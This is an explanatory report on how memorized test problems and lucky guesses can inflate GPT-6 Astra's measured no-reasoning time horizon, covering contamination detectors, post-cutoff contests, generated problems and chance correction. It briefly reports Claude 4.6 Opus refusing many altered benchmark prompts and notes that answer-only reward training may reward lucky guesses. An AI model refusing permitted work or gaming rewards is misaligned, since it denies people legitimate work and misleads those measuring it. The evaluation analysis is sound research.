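One detection method converts the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, as though the model had to answer at that layer. It records how strongly the probabilities favour one digit and how they change from layer to layer. A small neural network then uses this record to classify the problem as contaminated or clean.

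The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers for contaminated problems than for clean ones, where the preference built up more gradually. With the original wording, LogitTrace detected between 87.5% and 95.7% of contaminated problems across four models and wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 14.8% of clean ones. It was also better than a completion test at detecting reworded problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, it detected 63.1% of them, compared with 16.7% for the completion test.

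These rates depend on questionable labels. He et al. counted older AIME and MATH-500 problems as contaminated if the model could complete their text exactly, so LogitTrace partly learned to predict the result of a completion test. Their clean problems came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math, which they describe as newer than the models, but Minerva Math dates from 2022. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, and a model could settle on an answer early because a problem is easy, even if it has never seen the problem.

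They also ran a controlled experiment that avoids most of these objections. They trained a model repeatedly on a chosen set of problems and ran the same detector before and after. The share of problems it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%. Difficulty can't explain the rise, because the problems were the same both times. But the detector still missed more than half of them, even though the model had trained on them all and could by then reproduce the text of 78.5% exactly.

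### Why detection is harder in reasoning models

Current reasoning models get a lot of further training after they learn from web text, which can hide signs of contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the questions in six benchmarks, along with worked responses from a stronger model, then tested whether ten detection methods could tell those questions from the other half. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 50% for guessing.

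In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the test questions to the training data raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. At this stage, the best contamination detector had an AUROC of 89.1%, and a simple one based on the probability of the model's responses had 75.5%. After reinforcement learning on other questions, their AUROCs fell to 80.1% and 61.3%. With longer training, several detectors performed close to chance.

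The model still scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same two stages without the test questions, so it hadn't simply forgotten them. The researchers traced the loss of evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the AUROC of the simple detector fell by only about 2 percentage points.

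They also trained four finished reasoning models on the test questions as a final step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Yet the completion test did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC between 50.3% and 56.6% across the four models.

When the test questions appeared only in reinforcement learning, without worked responses, a short period of training didn't raise scores significantly. Contest problems often enter training this way, although leading developers may train on them for much longer.

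All of these models wrote out their reasoning, and the largest had about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the inflation could be quite different in a much larger model that answers immediately. The results still make it harder to trust a test that finds no contamination. Zawalski and colleagues found that the largest models generally had very low CoDeC scores and took this as support for the view that larger models rely less on memorization, but later training may instead have hidden some of the evidence.

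### What the tests can show about closed models

Outsiders can't inspect the training data or the internal layers of a closed model such as Astra. The table shows what each test requires and how much outsiders could learn from its result.

| Test | Access needed | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for the problem | The problem text | The model could have seen the problem | Weak evidence, since training data extend well beyond what searches find |
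| Partial-prompt completion | A way to make the model continue plain text | Strong evidence that it saw the text, if the missing part is long | Weak evidence, since later training can remove exact recall |
| CoDeC | The probability of every token in a given text | It probably trained on the dataset or on similar material | Weak evidence for a reasoning model |
| LogitTrace | The model's state at every layer | Evidence consistent with recall, but not proof | Weak evidence, given the high miss rate in the controlled experiment |

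Outsiders can search the web and try an adapted completion test. Closed models usually accept text only as part of a conversation, so a tester has to ask the model to continue a problem, and the model may refuse or reword the text. The other two tests usually require the developer's help. A developer can also search its own training data for exact copies of the test problems.

Even a perfect completion test would show only that a model had memorized the question, while a no-reasoning time horizon depends on whether the model can give the answer immediately. A more direct test would show the model the first 40% of a problem, with essential information missing, and require the final answer at once, so that the model could not write out the rest of the question and solve it. If the model did much better on these problems than on equally incomplete ones it had never seen, it would most likely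 be recalling the answers. Outsiders could run this test on a closed model, because it needs only a prompt and a reply. A low score would be less informative, since a model might recall the answer only when it sees the whole question.

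## Checks with new, private and generated problems

Tests for recall miss many memorized problems, so researchers also use problems that a model is unlikely to have memorized. They can wait for a new competition, pay people to write problems in private, alter known problems or have a program generate new ones. If a model does as well on these as on old public problems of the same difficulty, recall probably contributes little to its score. But all four kinds have drawbacks in an answer-only test, and new problems usually lack the human solving times needed to estimate a time horizon.

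### Competitions held after training

A post-cutoff problem is one that first appeared after the developer collected the model's training data. Annual competitions are a regular source. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on contest problems as soon as the organizers release them. Its evaluation covered 30 models and 149 problems from contests held in 2025. Of these problems, 143 had short answers and six required proofs.

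They also used the new problems to look for contamination in old ones, by comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The two exams could differ in difficulty, so they adjusted for this using human contestants' scores. For example, if the score that put a student in the top 10% was two points higher in 2024, a model unaffected by contamination should also have scored about two points higher that year. Most models beat the predicted score on the 2024 exam by 10 to 20 percentage points, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, beat it by nearly 60. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

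This is fairly good evidence of contamination, because it largely separates contamination from task familiarity. The two exams have the same format and topics, so practice on contest problems should help equally with both. However, it doesn't prove that the models had memorized answers, because the team's definition of contamination also covers developers who choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which could have happened with the 2024 exam. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so the excess could be quite different in an answer-only test.

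New contests sometimes contain old problems. The team found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were easier problems, and the team judged that they didn't affect the overall results.

The small number of problems is a bigger drawback. If a model solves half of a 30-problem contest, the 95% margin of error is 18 percentage points either way. *MathArena* reports much narrower margins of 2.7 to 4.1 points for average scores across four contests. Those margins match a calculation that treats four attempts at each of the 143 short-answer problems as 572 separate problems. But repeated attempts reveal little about how a model would do on other problems. Counting each problem once gives a margin of about 8 points for a model that solves half of them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's answers hardly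 varied, so repetition would help even less with that model.

Contests can also be too hard for answer-only testing. *MathArena* chose difficult contests because models had already saturated easier ones such as Kangaroo. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 11.7% of the 2025 AIME problems and 5.8% of the HMMT problems, even though it could write out its working. When a model fails almost every problem, its horizon is shorter than nearly all of them, so there is almost no data near it for fitting the curve. This matters less for Astra, which got 77% of the suite's competition problems right.

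The safest problems for testing Astra would come from contests held after its release on September 3, 2026, because OpenAI's system card describes the training data only as "diverse datasets". The *MathArena* calendar for 2025 lists four short-answer contests in November. If they take place at the same time this year, researchers could soon run a clean test.

### Problems written in private

To measure contamination in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the data company Scale AI had people write a new, closely matching set called GSM1k. *Math*, the company's mathematics leaderboard page, describes how they made it.

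The writers worked without language models and were told not to copy or paraphrase existing problems. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the company discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. A separate group of 20 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, to check that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. People also tried to pick out one GSM1k problem shown with four from GSM8K, which they would do one time in five by guessing.

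GSM1k closely matches GSM8K, so a model that does much worse on GSM1k has probably benefited from contamination. Practice on this type of problem helps with both sets, so the comparison can't detect task familiarity.

Scale AI published only 50 of the problems, but to test a closed model it had to send the questions through the developer's service, and the developer could keep a copy. Scale AI acknowledges that the protection depends on developers taking care not to train on variations of the data. Developers wouldn't receive the answer key, but a strong model could work out nearly all the answers. The best model on Scale AI's leaderboard, retired in January 2025, got 96.6% right.

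GSM1k may no longer be private. The no-reasoning suite lists it as one of 31 public short-answer benchmarks, and its evaluation of Astra used 1,205 GSM1k questions, which suggests that far more than 50 are now available. Astra's training data could therefore include them.

The problems are only about as hard as a fifth-grade exam, so even if they had stayed private, they couldn't be used to find where a strong model begins to fail on longer tasks. The timed check also measured the difficulty of the whole set, but estimating a horizon requires a time for each problem.

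Harder private sets are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions from many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors, according to *MathArena*. *MathArena* also objects that outsiders can't verify results on private sets and that the owners can choose which organizations get access.

### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers can also keep a problem's mathematics and change its text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such changes to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without altering the numbers or the answers. The mildest inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, which doesn't change the meaning. Others reverse the letters of each word, alternate the words of two problems, or write the text in a zigzag across several rows. For all but the mildest change, the prompt explained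 how the text had been changed so that the model could restore the original problem and then solve it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% in accuracy, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused many of the prompts.

The large losses have more to do with reading the altered text than with memorization. In two of the alterations, the problem is written back and forth across a grid, along the rows in one and along the columns in the other. On the 2024 AIME, Gemini scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. The problems and answers were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how hard the text was to read.

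A small loss doesn't rule out memorization either. Once a model has restored the original problem, it can recall the answer to it.

In an answer-only test, the model would have to unscramble the text and solve the problem without writing anything, so a low score might mean only that it couldn't unscramble the text. Human times would also have to include the unscrambling. Golikov and colleagues describe unscrambling as easy for a person with pen and paper, but rearranging a paragraph letter by letter could take longer than solving a short problem. Milder changes would avoid most of these difficulties but leave more of the original wording for the model to recognize.

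Changing the numbers is a more direct way to make recalled answers wrong. In the earlier marble problem, adding one white marble raises the number of different pairs from 7 to 11. A model that still answers 7 may be recalling the original answer. If it answers 11, it hasn't simply recalled that answer, although it may have learned the method from similar problems.

Golikov and colleagues object that new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a failure may not reflect poor reasoning. The objection is stronger for answer-only tests, where the model can't write down intermediate results. Researchers would also need to check that people still take about the same time to solve the changed problems.

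### Problems generated by a program

A program can create a fresh test for every model. In *BEYONDBENCH*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built 44 tasks with program-generated problems, from simple arithmetic to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each task has more than 10^15 possible combinations of settings and random seeds (numbers that determine the program's random choices). Assuming that a training set contains fewer than 10^12 items, they estimate that the chance it includes a particular test problem is below one in a thousand (10^12/10^15).

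That estimate may be too optimistic for answer-only tests. Different seeds can produce the same problem, especially when the problems are small, and a model that can't write anything down may need small problems. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a training set could easily contain them all. Srivastava and colleagues also used seed 42 throughout so that others could reproduce their results, but anyone with the program can therefore generate the same test. For larger problems, choosing a new seed fixes this with almost no effort.

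The calculation covers only exact copies. A developer could train a model on millions of generated Sudoku grids without including any grid from the test, and the model would still become very familiar with Sudoku.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic to make such practice less useful. Its program takes calculations from GSM8K and applies one of nine changes, such as letting plus mean times, so that 123 + 10 equals 1,230. The prompt can explain the new rule or leave the model to infer it from examples. GPT-5 got 83.7% of the answers right when the prompt only explained the rule, and 96.4% when it also gave 512 examples. These tests allowed written reasoning, so answer-only scores could be much lower.

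A new rule doesn't always produce a new answer. One example in the paper swaps the digits 1 and 2 in the question and again in the result. The sum 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. A model that ignores the new rules and does ordinary arithmetic still gets about 20% of the questions right.

A program can supply the answer to each problem but not the time a person needs to solve it. Researchers would have to time people on a sample of problems of each size and estimate the times for the rest. They could reuse those timings for later batches, so generated problems would take less work over time than new contests. If the rules were unfamiliar, though, people would get faster with practice, and researchers would have to decide whether to use the time for the first attempt or the twentieth.

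Generated problems could also provide the long tasks the suite lacks, but many would be long only because they are repetitive. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks, so going from five disks to eight raises the minimum from 31 moves to 255. A person who knows the method spends most of the extra time repeating it. Success on such a task might be weak evidence of how well a model can silently plan something new.

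### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Rohan Subramani was puzzled that Astra's no-reasoning horizon seemed to be about 30 minutes, when those of earlier models were only two or three minutes and had been doubling about once a year. He also thought that the number of consecutive steps Astra could carry out without writing anything was within a factor of two of the number for the much older GPT-4. His best guess was that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems.

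To check, he wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, in which each step depends on the answer to the previous one. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 540 samples per model. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any sample.

In one set of questions, the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a particular capital city's airport is named. The easiest version names the capital. The harder versions give only a river, a city on that river, or a person born in that city, so the model has to work out more steps.

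| What the question names | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The river | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| A city on the river | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| A person born in that city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Another question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a certain grain. Astra answered correctly in all 20 samples and Sol in none. Subramani then identified the grain only through a country's national drink, and the country only through its flag. Astra still got every sample right, and Sol got one of 20. But when he showed the models an encoded message with its solution and asked them to decode another, both failed every time.

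Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani concluded that Astra could do much more reasoning without writing it out, and he no longer strongly suspected contamination. He thinks the improvement may come from looping, in which a model runs its input through the same layers more than once. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but he doesn't find that explanation satisfying.

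His change of mind is reasonable, but the new questions don't directly test whether Astra had seen the old ones. He suspected contamination because he couldn't see how else Astra could have improved so much. Memorized test answers can't explain Astra's large improvement on the new questions, so he now has less reason to suspect contamination. Astra could still have both improved at silent reasoning and memorized some of the suite's competition problems.

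The test was also small and informal, as Subramani acknowledges. The 540 samples come from only 24 prompts, several of them variations on the same chain, so they provide much less evidence than 540 different questions would. The fall from 70% to 62% in the table is well within random variation, but the fall to 20% is probably real. Astra may also have guessed some answers, since most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only a few likely elements. Later models may train on the questions now that they are public.

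Astra sometimes gets non-puzzle questions wrong that Subramani thinks a person who knows the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes. These failures are consistent with a 30-minute horizon, because a horizon averages over a particular mix of tasks. Astra can be very good at 30-minute contest problems and poor at some two-minute questions. In a comment on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader argued that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't follow the logistic curve as tasks get longer.

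### Comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra

The suite's own results are another way to judge how much memorization could explain. The table compares the two models on four benchmarks, and its last column divides Astra's gain by the share of questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Gain in points | Gain as a share of GPT-5.5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 38 | 62% |
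| GSM1k | 84% | 97% | 13 | 81% |
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% | 37 | 100% |
| Hash | 4% | 20% | 16 | 17% |

GPT-5.5 missed 61% of the 897 competition problems, or about 547. Suppose that Astra could solve exactly the same problems as GPT-5.5 and that every additional correct answer came from memory. Astra would then have to immediately recall the answers to roughly 340 of the problems that GPT-5.5 missed, or about 62% of them (38/61).

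Recall on that scale is possible but seems unlikely. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the endings of more than half the problems in MATH-500, so a developer's training data can contain much of a well-known set. But GPT-5.5 also came from OpenAI and had probably been trained on many of the same public problems, so Astra would have had to memorize far more of them than GPT-5.5 did. This could have happened if Astra was trained on much more contest material or retained more of it, but outsiders can't check either.

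Program-generated benchmarks should provide a cleaner comparison, but the suite's team doesn't say which ones they are. People wrote the problems in GSM1k and the competition set. A program probably generated N-hop lookup, since its number of steps, N, can be adjusted (Astra answered perfectly up to N = 10). Hash is harder to classify, but its name suggests questions about hash functions, which turn an input into a short code, and a program could easily generate those.

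If a program generated fresh questions for both benchmarks, memorized answers can't explain gains of 37 and 16 points. Those gains would then support the view that Astra is better at answering without written reasoning. But they don't show how much of the 38-point gain in competition mathematics is real, because a model can improve by different amounts on different tasks. The two models also ran with different prompts and settings, which could account for part of any gain.

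Some results fit less well with a long horizon. Astra still got only 20% of the hash questions right, and its Sudoku score rose by 6 points, from 25% to 31%. The team's median estimate of Astra's horizon is 1.5 minutes on hash, compared with 24.3 minutes on competition mathematics. Memorized contest answers could produce this gap, but so could differences between the tasks, since many contest problems have a shortcut that a well-practised model can recognize, while a hash calculation may have none. Astra made no errors on n-hop lookup, so that benchmark can't be used to locate its horizon.

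### What filler tokens suggest

Astra's gain on competition mathematics grew, up to a point, as the team added more filler (counting numbers placed after the question).

| Counting numbers added | Gain in competition mathematics (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

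The counting numbers contain no information about the problem, but the model has to process each one, which gives it more room for calculation before it answers. If the model were simply recalling answers, the numbers shouldn't help, since it should be able to retrieve an answer stored next to its question without 500 extra tokens. With 500 numbers, Astra correctly answered more than half of the 22.9% of problems it had missed. It most likely calculated many of those answers, but this is an inference from the scores, because nobody outside OpenAI can observe the calculation.

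The pattern makes some other explanations for the gain less likely. The team compared the same questions with and without filler, so a different mix of questions can't explain it. They also added a sentence about filler to the system prompt, but that sentence alone probably explains little, because the same change raised the score by only 2.1 points when there were ten numbers.

However, filler doesn't help on every task. Adding ten numbers lowered Astra's score by 14.2 points on a benchmark of strategic-scheming questions with numeric answers. With 500 numbers, Astra gained 3.7 points on both hash and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It isn't clear why filler helped so much more on competition mathematics than on hash.

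The extra tokens might also help a model recall an answer indirectly, by giving it more room for calculation. If Astra had seen a solution in which the answer came after a page of working, it might have to reconstruct part of that working internally to reach the answer.

The more important limitation is that the gain concerns problems Astra missed without filler. It provides little evidence about how Astra answered the 77.1% it already got right, which determine the headline horizon. Astra could have recalled some of those answers and still used the extra tokens to calculate answers to problems it had missed.

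### Partial contamination and task familiarity

Partial contamination fits all of these results. Let m be the share of competition answers that Astra has memorized and s its success rate on the rest. Its overall score is then:

score = m + (1 − m)s

If Astra has memorized none of the answers, it solves 77% of the problems. If it has memorized a fifth of them, it must solve about 71% of the other problems to score 77% overall, and if it has memorized two fifths, about 62%. Its score on the other problems falls to GPT-5.5's score of 39% only if it has memorized 62% of the answers.

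The filler result makes that last case harder to believe. Filler shouldn't help with answers that Astra already recalls correctly, so the whole gain would have to come from the other 38% of problems. Adding counting numbers would have to raise success on those from 39% to about 72%. If Astra had memorized only a fifth of the answers, its success on the rest would need to rise only from 71% to 87%, which is much easier to believe.

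Task familiarity is even harder to exclude. A model may need extra tokens even to carry out a method it has practised on thousands of contest problems. Practice on generated lookup chains would help with n-hop questions the model has never seen. Subramani's prompts were new, but researchers have long used multi-hop questions to test language models, so Astra may have had plenty of practice at answering similar ones.

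A contest held after Astra's release could at least test for memorized answers. If its problems were as hard as those in the suite, 30 of them would give a margin of error of about 15 points around a score of 77%. That is enough to distinguish 77% from 39%, but not from 71%. Researchers would need about 190 new problems to reduce the margin to 6 points, more than the total number of short-answer problems in the *MathArena* contests from 2025.

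## Short numeric answers and guessing

A model can also guess the right answer to a problem it has neither seen before nor solved. An answer-only test forces it to guess whenever it can't finish the work in time. Short answers make those guesses more likely to be right.

### Why answer-only tests use short answers

Short answers are easy to grade, and they also limit how much the model can reason while answering. Each extra token in an answer gives the model another pass through its layers, and that pass can use the tokens already written. If a problem asks for three numbers in order, the model can use the first number it writes to work out the second, so the answer acts as a very short chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* calls the suite's short-answer benchmarks "single-forward pass" tasks.

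The number of passes also depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the tokenizer has a single token for every whole number up to 999, the model must produce any AIME answer in one pass, while a four-digit answer takes at least two. If it cuts numbers into single digits, 809 takes three passes and 25 takes two, and nothing special happens at 1,000. The extra passes may not help much, because the model has to write the 8 in 809 first, and it usually has to work out most of the answer to know that digit. Researchers therefore need to check each model's tokenizer to see whether it treats answers under 1,000 differently.

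### Uniform, common and informed guesses

A uniform guess is a random choice among all the allowed answers. It is right 25% of the time on a question with four options and 0.1% of the time on an AIME problem, which allows a thousand answers.

A model can score higher than uniform random guessing by always giving the most common answer. People who write problems prefer neat results, so small whole numbers are correct far more often than they would be if all answers were equally likely.

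An informed guess uses partial work on the problem. In a counting problem, for example, a model might infer from the symmetry that the answer is a positive multiple of 12, and estimate that it is no greater than 240. That leaves 20 candidates, so a random choice among them is right 5% of the time, which is 50 times the rate for a uniform guess over the whole answer range. The chance is higher still if the model can identify which candidates are more likely.

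Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They call a task vulnerable if a model can succeed by "random, heuristic, or semi-informed guessing", and built AI scanners that search records of a model's work for signs of this. An answer-only test produces no such record, so researchers have to look for guessing in the answers themselves.

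Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, provide some of the best evidence on informed guesses. They used a small model, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with rewards for correct final answers. They had it give only an answer to each problem, and listed the 64 answers it was most likely to give. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time.

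They also print 13 of the 64 candidates for each of three AIME problems, and the numbers follow clear patterns:

- For the problem whose answer is 468, 12 of the 13 candidates are multiples of 13.
- For the problem whose answer is 540, 11 of the 13 are multiples of 12.
- For the problem whose answer is 809, the candidates include exactly a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, the year of the exam. They also include 807, 808, 809 and 810, which are all close to two fifths of 2024.

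The model seems to have worked out something about each answer, but not enough to determine it. Mang and colleagues think that memorization also contributes. They argue that guessing is unlikely because the AIME allows a thousand answers, but that rules out only uniform guesses. Their argument against informed guesses is better, because the correct answer made the list about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or sets of numbers. They acknowledge that the evidence for memorization is only correlational.

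Wrong answers also cluster. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each of 90 AIME problems with reasoning mode off. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 14.1% of the time for the smaller model and 9.6% for the larger one. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the allowed range, they would match about 0.1% of the time. The observed rates are about what you would get by choosing at random among seven to ten equally likely wrong answers.

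This is weaker evidence of guessing than it may seem. A model with its reasoning mode switched off can still write some working in its reply, so two answers could match because the model made the same mistake twice. The figures also don't show how often a guess is right, but they make it hard to believe that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly between 0 and 999.

### How guessable the answers in MATH are

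Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the 7,500 training problems in MATH by the form of their answers. They could extract an answer for 7,399 of them. The guess rate in the table is the chance that a random answer of the right form is correct. They treat it as zero for forms with no natural limit, such as algebraic expressions.

| Form of the answer | Problems | Share | Guess rate |
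|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 1,806 | 24.41% | 4.76% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 1,701 | 22.99% | 0.50% |
| Algebraic expression | 1,544 | 20.87% | 0 |
| Larger integer | 1,206 | 16.30% | 0 |
| Simple fraction | 556 | 7.51% | 1.00% |
| Several values or a list | 270 | 3.65% | 0 |
| Other | 121 | 1.64% | 0 |
| Short decimal | 116 | 1.57% | 0 |
| Choice from a listed set | 46 | 0.62% | 20.00% |
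| Percentage | 31 | 0.42% | 0.99% |
| Empty | 2 | 0.03% | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call an answer form bounded if its guess rate is at least 0.5%. They count 55.95% of the problems as having bounded answers, falling from 69.2% at the easiest level to 45.9% at the hardest. These figures are probably too high, because they assume about 100 simple fractions with a numerator and denominator of at most 20. There are 235 positive ones, even without whole numbers, so the guess rate is below 0.5%. If fractions are not counted as bounded, the share is about 48%.

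At the rates in the table, a model that always knew the form of the answer and guessed uniformly within it would get about 1.5% of all the problems right. A model that answered "2" every time would do better, at 2.69%. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems, and the hundred most common cover about half. Guessing at random among the top ten would score about 2.1%, a tenth of their combined share, because each guess can name only one of them. The paper gives the full 20.6% as the score for this strategy.

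These rates are small for most purposes, but they describe a model that has no information about the question except the form of its answer. In the earlier example with multiples of 12, a model that had narrowed the answer down to the 20 candidates would guess right 5% of the time, even though more than half of those candidates are above 100, where the table gives a guess rate of zero.

Training may also make models better at guessing. Wang and colleagues study GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which successful attempts at a problem count for more when they are rare. If only one attempt in 16 is right, it gets 3.87 times the weight it would get if half were right. Training rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same weight as a sound solution. A model could plausibly learn to guess well on short-answer problems this way, but the paper doesn't measure whether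 the trained models guessed more often.

### Correcting scores for chance

If a is the raw accuracy and c is the guess rate, the chance-corrected score is:

corrected score = (a − c)/(1 − c)

For example, a model that gets 55% on questions with four options has a corrected score of (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%.

Correcting for guessing works well when the test's design determines the guess rate. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used the same formula in a study where eight language models looked for the first false step in written physics solutions. The models named the exact step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions. Accepting a neighbouring step as well raised this figure by 11.1 percentage points, but it also made a random choice of step more likely to count. After correction, the score rose only from 19.9% to 20.1%.

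Multiple choice suits the formula because a uniform guess among k options is right 1/k of the time. But a model may do better than 1/k without solving the problem. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models answered many questions correctly from the options alone. If a model can always rule out two of four options, its guess rate is 50%, and a raw score of 55% means it solved only 10% of the problems.

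For free numeric answers, the formula barely changes the score if the guess rate is 0.1%. GPT-5.5's 39% on the suite's competition problems becomes 38.9%. It would be 35.8% with a guess rate of 5%, and 23.8% with 20%. The answer format isn't enough to tell which rate is right, because the rate depends on how far the model can narrow down the candidates. The rate also varies from problem to problem and is probably higher for more capable models.

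### What share of correct answers are lucky

The same reasoning shows how many correct answers are lucky guesses. Let s be the share of problems the model solves. It guesses on the rest and gets a fraction c of those right, so its raw accuracy is:

a = s + (1 − s)c

Solving for s gives the chance-correction formula. The lucky answers are the second term, (1 − s)c, and dividing them by all the correct answers gives their share, L. Because 1 − s equals (1 − a)/(1 − c), the result simplifies to:

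L = [c/(1 − c)] / [a/(1 − a)]

The lucky share is therefore the odds that a guess is right divided by the odds that a given answer is right. Wang and colleagues use an equivalent formula for a very small model that got 31.9% on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions. The odds are 0.25 for a guess and 0.468 for the score, so 53.4% of its correct answers were lucky. They set the lucky share to zero on free-answer benchmarks such as MATH-500, which doesn't fit well with their finding that "2" is right 2.69% of the time. At that guess rate, about 3% of the model's correct answers on MATH-500 would be lucky.

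The next table applies the formula to several scores, including those of Astra (77%) and GPT-5.5 (39%) on the suite's competition problems.

| Raw score | Lucky share if c is 0.1% | If c is 5% | If c is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.03% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 39% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 39% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 16% | 75% |

Lucky guesses matter most on problems the model rarely solves, which are usually the longest, so guessing tends to lengthen the time horizon. At a guess rate of 5%, luck adds little to the score of a model that gets most problems right, but at 20% it would account for much of GPT-5.5's score.

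Guessing does not plausibly explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 on these problems. If both models have a guess rate of 5%, correcting for it widens the gap from 38 points to 40, because GPT-5.5, the weaker model, guesses on more problems. Astra may well be the better guesser, but to account for the whole lead, its guesses would have to be right on about 62% of the problems GPT-5.5 missed. A model that can guess that well has already done most of the work of solving them.

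### Right answers from wrong work

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether a correct answer came from a valid argument. In their contamination study, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B got exactly one AIME 2025 problem right, but through faulty reasoning. They attributed the correct answer to chance, since they had graded only the final number. With uniform guesses, the chance of at least one lucky hit in 30 problems is about 3%. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right, it would be 79%. One case can't establish that the model's guesses were informed, but informed guessing would make a lucky hit much less surprising.

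In a study by Mang and colleagues, four annotators examined solutions in which the team's small model had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, and sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming that a rule holds for every n | 21 |
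| Miracle step | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 when x is 5, but only the absolute value matters | 15 |

Some reasoning errors are closer to guessing than others. A student who forgets to check that x isn't zero may still understand the problem. Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, or trusting a pattern after three cases, is an informed guess that often works on contest problems. A model could take the same shortcuts in an answer-only test and get full marks.

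A miracle step is a jump to the correct result with no valid argument leading to it. On problems with a miracle step, the correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely direct answers 83% of the time, compared with 63% on problems with the other flaws. The model may therefore have been able to guess the answer before it started writing, from memory or partial calculation.

Stronger models also reached correct answers by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested four of them on 32 problems and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens on ordinary tests, because the researchers chose problems on which the small model had reached every correct answer by flawed reasoning.

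In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues found that correct answers were much less often due to luck. They collected 237 written solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those contained an error. In 22 cases, the error did not undermine the answer: eight were in explorations the model abandoned or steps it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the conclusion. Only the other two solutions had no valid argument for the answer.

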